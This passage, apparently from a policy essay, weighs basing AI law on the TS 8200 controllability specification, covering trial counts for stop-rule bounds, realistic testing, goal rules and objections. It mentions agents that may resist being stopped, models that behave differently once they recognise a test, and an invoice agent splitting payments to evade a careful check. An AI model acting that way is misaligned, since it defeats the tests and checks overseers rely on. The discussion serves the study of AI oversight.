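| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
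| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

If each trial takes two minutes, 300 trials take 10 hours and 30,000 take 1,000 hours. A maker can finish the larger test overnight by running 100 copies of the agent at once. It can't copy people, and an accountant would need about 25 working weeks to take part in all 30,000 trials, so a test of whether accountants notice problems can support only a much weaker bound. Physical tests are expensive too, and the 500 successful stops in the delivery robot's test support a bound of only 0.6%.

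A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need roughly 470 trials to support a bound of 1%. If the maker fixes the fault instead, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different product. Strictly speaking, an agent that learns overnight would also need a new count every morning.

The trials must also resemble real use. Stopping the agent 30,000 times while it drafts the same invoice is little evidence that it will stop during a payment. Establishing a 1% bound for each of four working states takes 1,200 trials. In some trials, the agent should have a reason to resist, for example because the stop command arrives just before it finishes a task it was trained to complete.

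The inference is even weaker for models that can recognise tests, because a model that always stops when a task looks like a test may behave differently when the task looks real.

### What a rule about goals would add

In the last row of the table on the stop rule, the agent complies fully but still has the wrong objective. A rule closer to alignment would have to address that case. It might require the maker to write down the agent's intended objective, test in unfamiliar situations whether the agent pursues something else, correct any departure, and test again.

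Part of this is as testable as stopping. The maker could give the agent 300 invoices slightly above the amount that triggers a careful check. If it splits none of them, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of splitting. But the test covers only splitting, so it wouldn't reveal whether the agent had also learned to pay first whichever supplier sends the most reminders.

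The calculation works only when somebody has defined what counts as a failure. One sentence can define it for a stop command, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a learned objective could be wrong. A long run of clean results is therefore evidence only against the faults on the list. This is a good reason for a rule on goals to require more than a fixed test and include a continuing search for faults, as the Code of Practice does.

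A rule about goals must also specify whose intention counts. The finance director may want to keep cash in the bank as long as possible, while the accountant wants to pay small suppliers early. The stop rule avoids this dispute because it requires only a register of who may press the button.

### The case for using TS 8200

Few people seem to have argued publicly for or against basing a law on TS 8200. The reseller's page for ISO/IEC (2024) recommends the specification wherever human or external oversight must reliably regain or share control, but the reseller benefits from selling more copies. SC 42's decision to extend TS 8200 in ISO/IEC 42105 is a better sign that experts find it useful. Most of the relevant arguments come from wider debates about oversight, standards and corrigibility.

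One advantage of citing TS 8200 is a shared vocabulary. A contract between a German buyer and a Korean supplier could easily leave "safe state" undefined, as the AI Act does. If the contract cited TS 8200, the parties would at least agree on the meaning of "safe state", "control point" and "transfer of control". They would still have to specify which states of their system are safe.

Alignment would also add testability. The JRC wants European standards to contain clear criteria that somebody can verify, and warns that a large number of abstract or open requirements would be counterproductive. The stop rule is a good example of such a criterion once the parties have specified the state and the time. It partly answers Langer and colleagues' concern about vague standards.

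Nayebi's argument that corrigibility is a more neutral target than full alignment also supports a stop rule. Two companies that disagree about which suppliers deserve early payment can both want an agent that stops when told to. Legislators with different political views could probably agree on such a rule more easily than on what an AI system should value.

### The case against, and how much of it drafting can fix

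JRC's rule on guidance is a reason not to cite ISO/IEC 42105 as a source of binding duties. It may also be a reason not to cite TS 8200 that way, depending on how the specification's short requirements clause is worded. The objection is weaker if a legislator borrows only the definitions and writes the duties into the law itself. That would also protect the law from changes to TS 8200, which SC 42 is due to review soon. If a law cited the specification without a date, the law's meaning could change when the committee revised the text. The committee has a reason to keep TS 8200 because 42105 extends it, but could still revise it.

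ISO/IEC deliberately left open who or what the controller is. A company could therefore satisfy the illustrative rule with a second program that stops the first, without involving a person. Article 14 rules this out for high-risk systems by requiring oversight by natural persons. Other laws could do the same in one sentence, for example by requiring that at least one person can always suspend the system and that no program can overrule them.

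False assurance, the weakness that Langer and colleagues see in checklists, is harder to fix. A certificate showing that an agent stopped in all 30,000 trials would impress a customer, but it would not show whether the accountant notices a forged invoice or whether the agent has learned to split large invoices.

A legislator could require the certificate to state what the test didn't cover, though few customers may read that part. A safer law would make the stop rule one of several conditions for sale, alongside an experiment with real overseers and a search for learned faults. This would cost more and lose much of the appeal of a simple rule.

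The remaining objection is that an obedient system also obeys a bad controller. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues raised a version of this with the example of a toddler in a self-driving car. In a company, an employee planning a fraud could suspend the agent that checks payments and then approve a forged invoice by hand.

The objection is much stronger against a duty to obey every instruction than against a duty to stop. An invoice agent that had to obey every instruction would pay the fraudster itself. If it only had to stop, the fraudster would have to make the payment, and the bank's checks and a second signature could still block it. A stop is also easy to reverse if the named state is safe, which is why Carey and Everitt included harmless shutdown among their conditions.

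Some systems can't be stopped harmlessly. A program that controls a patient's ventilator can't safely suspend itself, so the named state would have to be something like "continue at the last settings approved by a doctor and sound an alarm". The drafter of a general rule can't choose that state in advance for every product, so someone who knows the product and the people it could hurt has to choose it.
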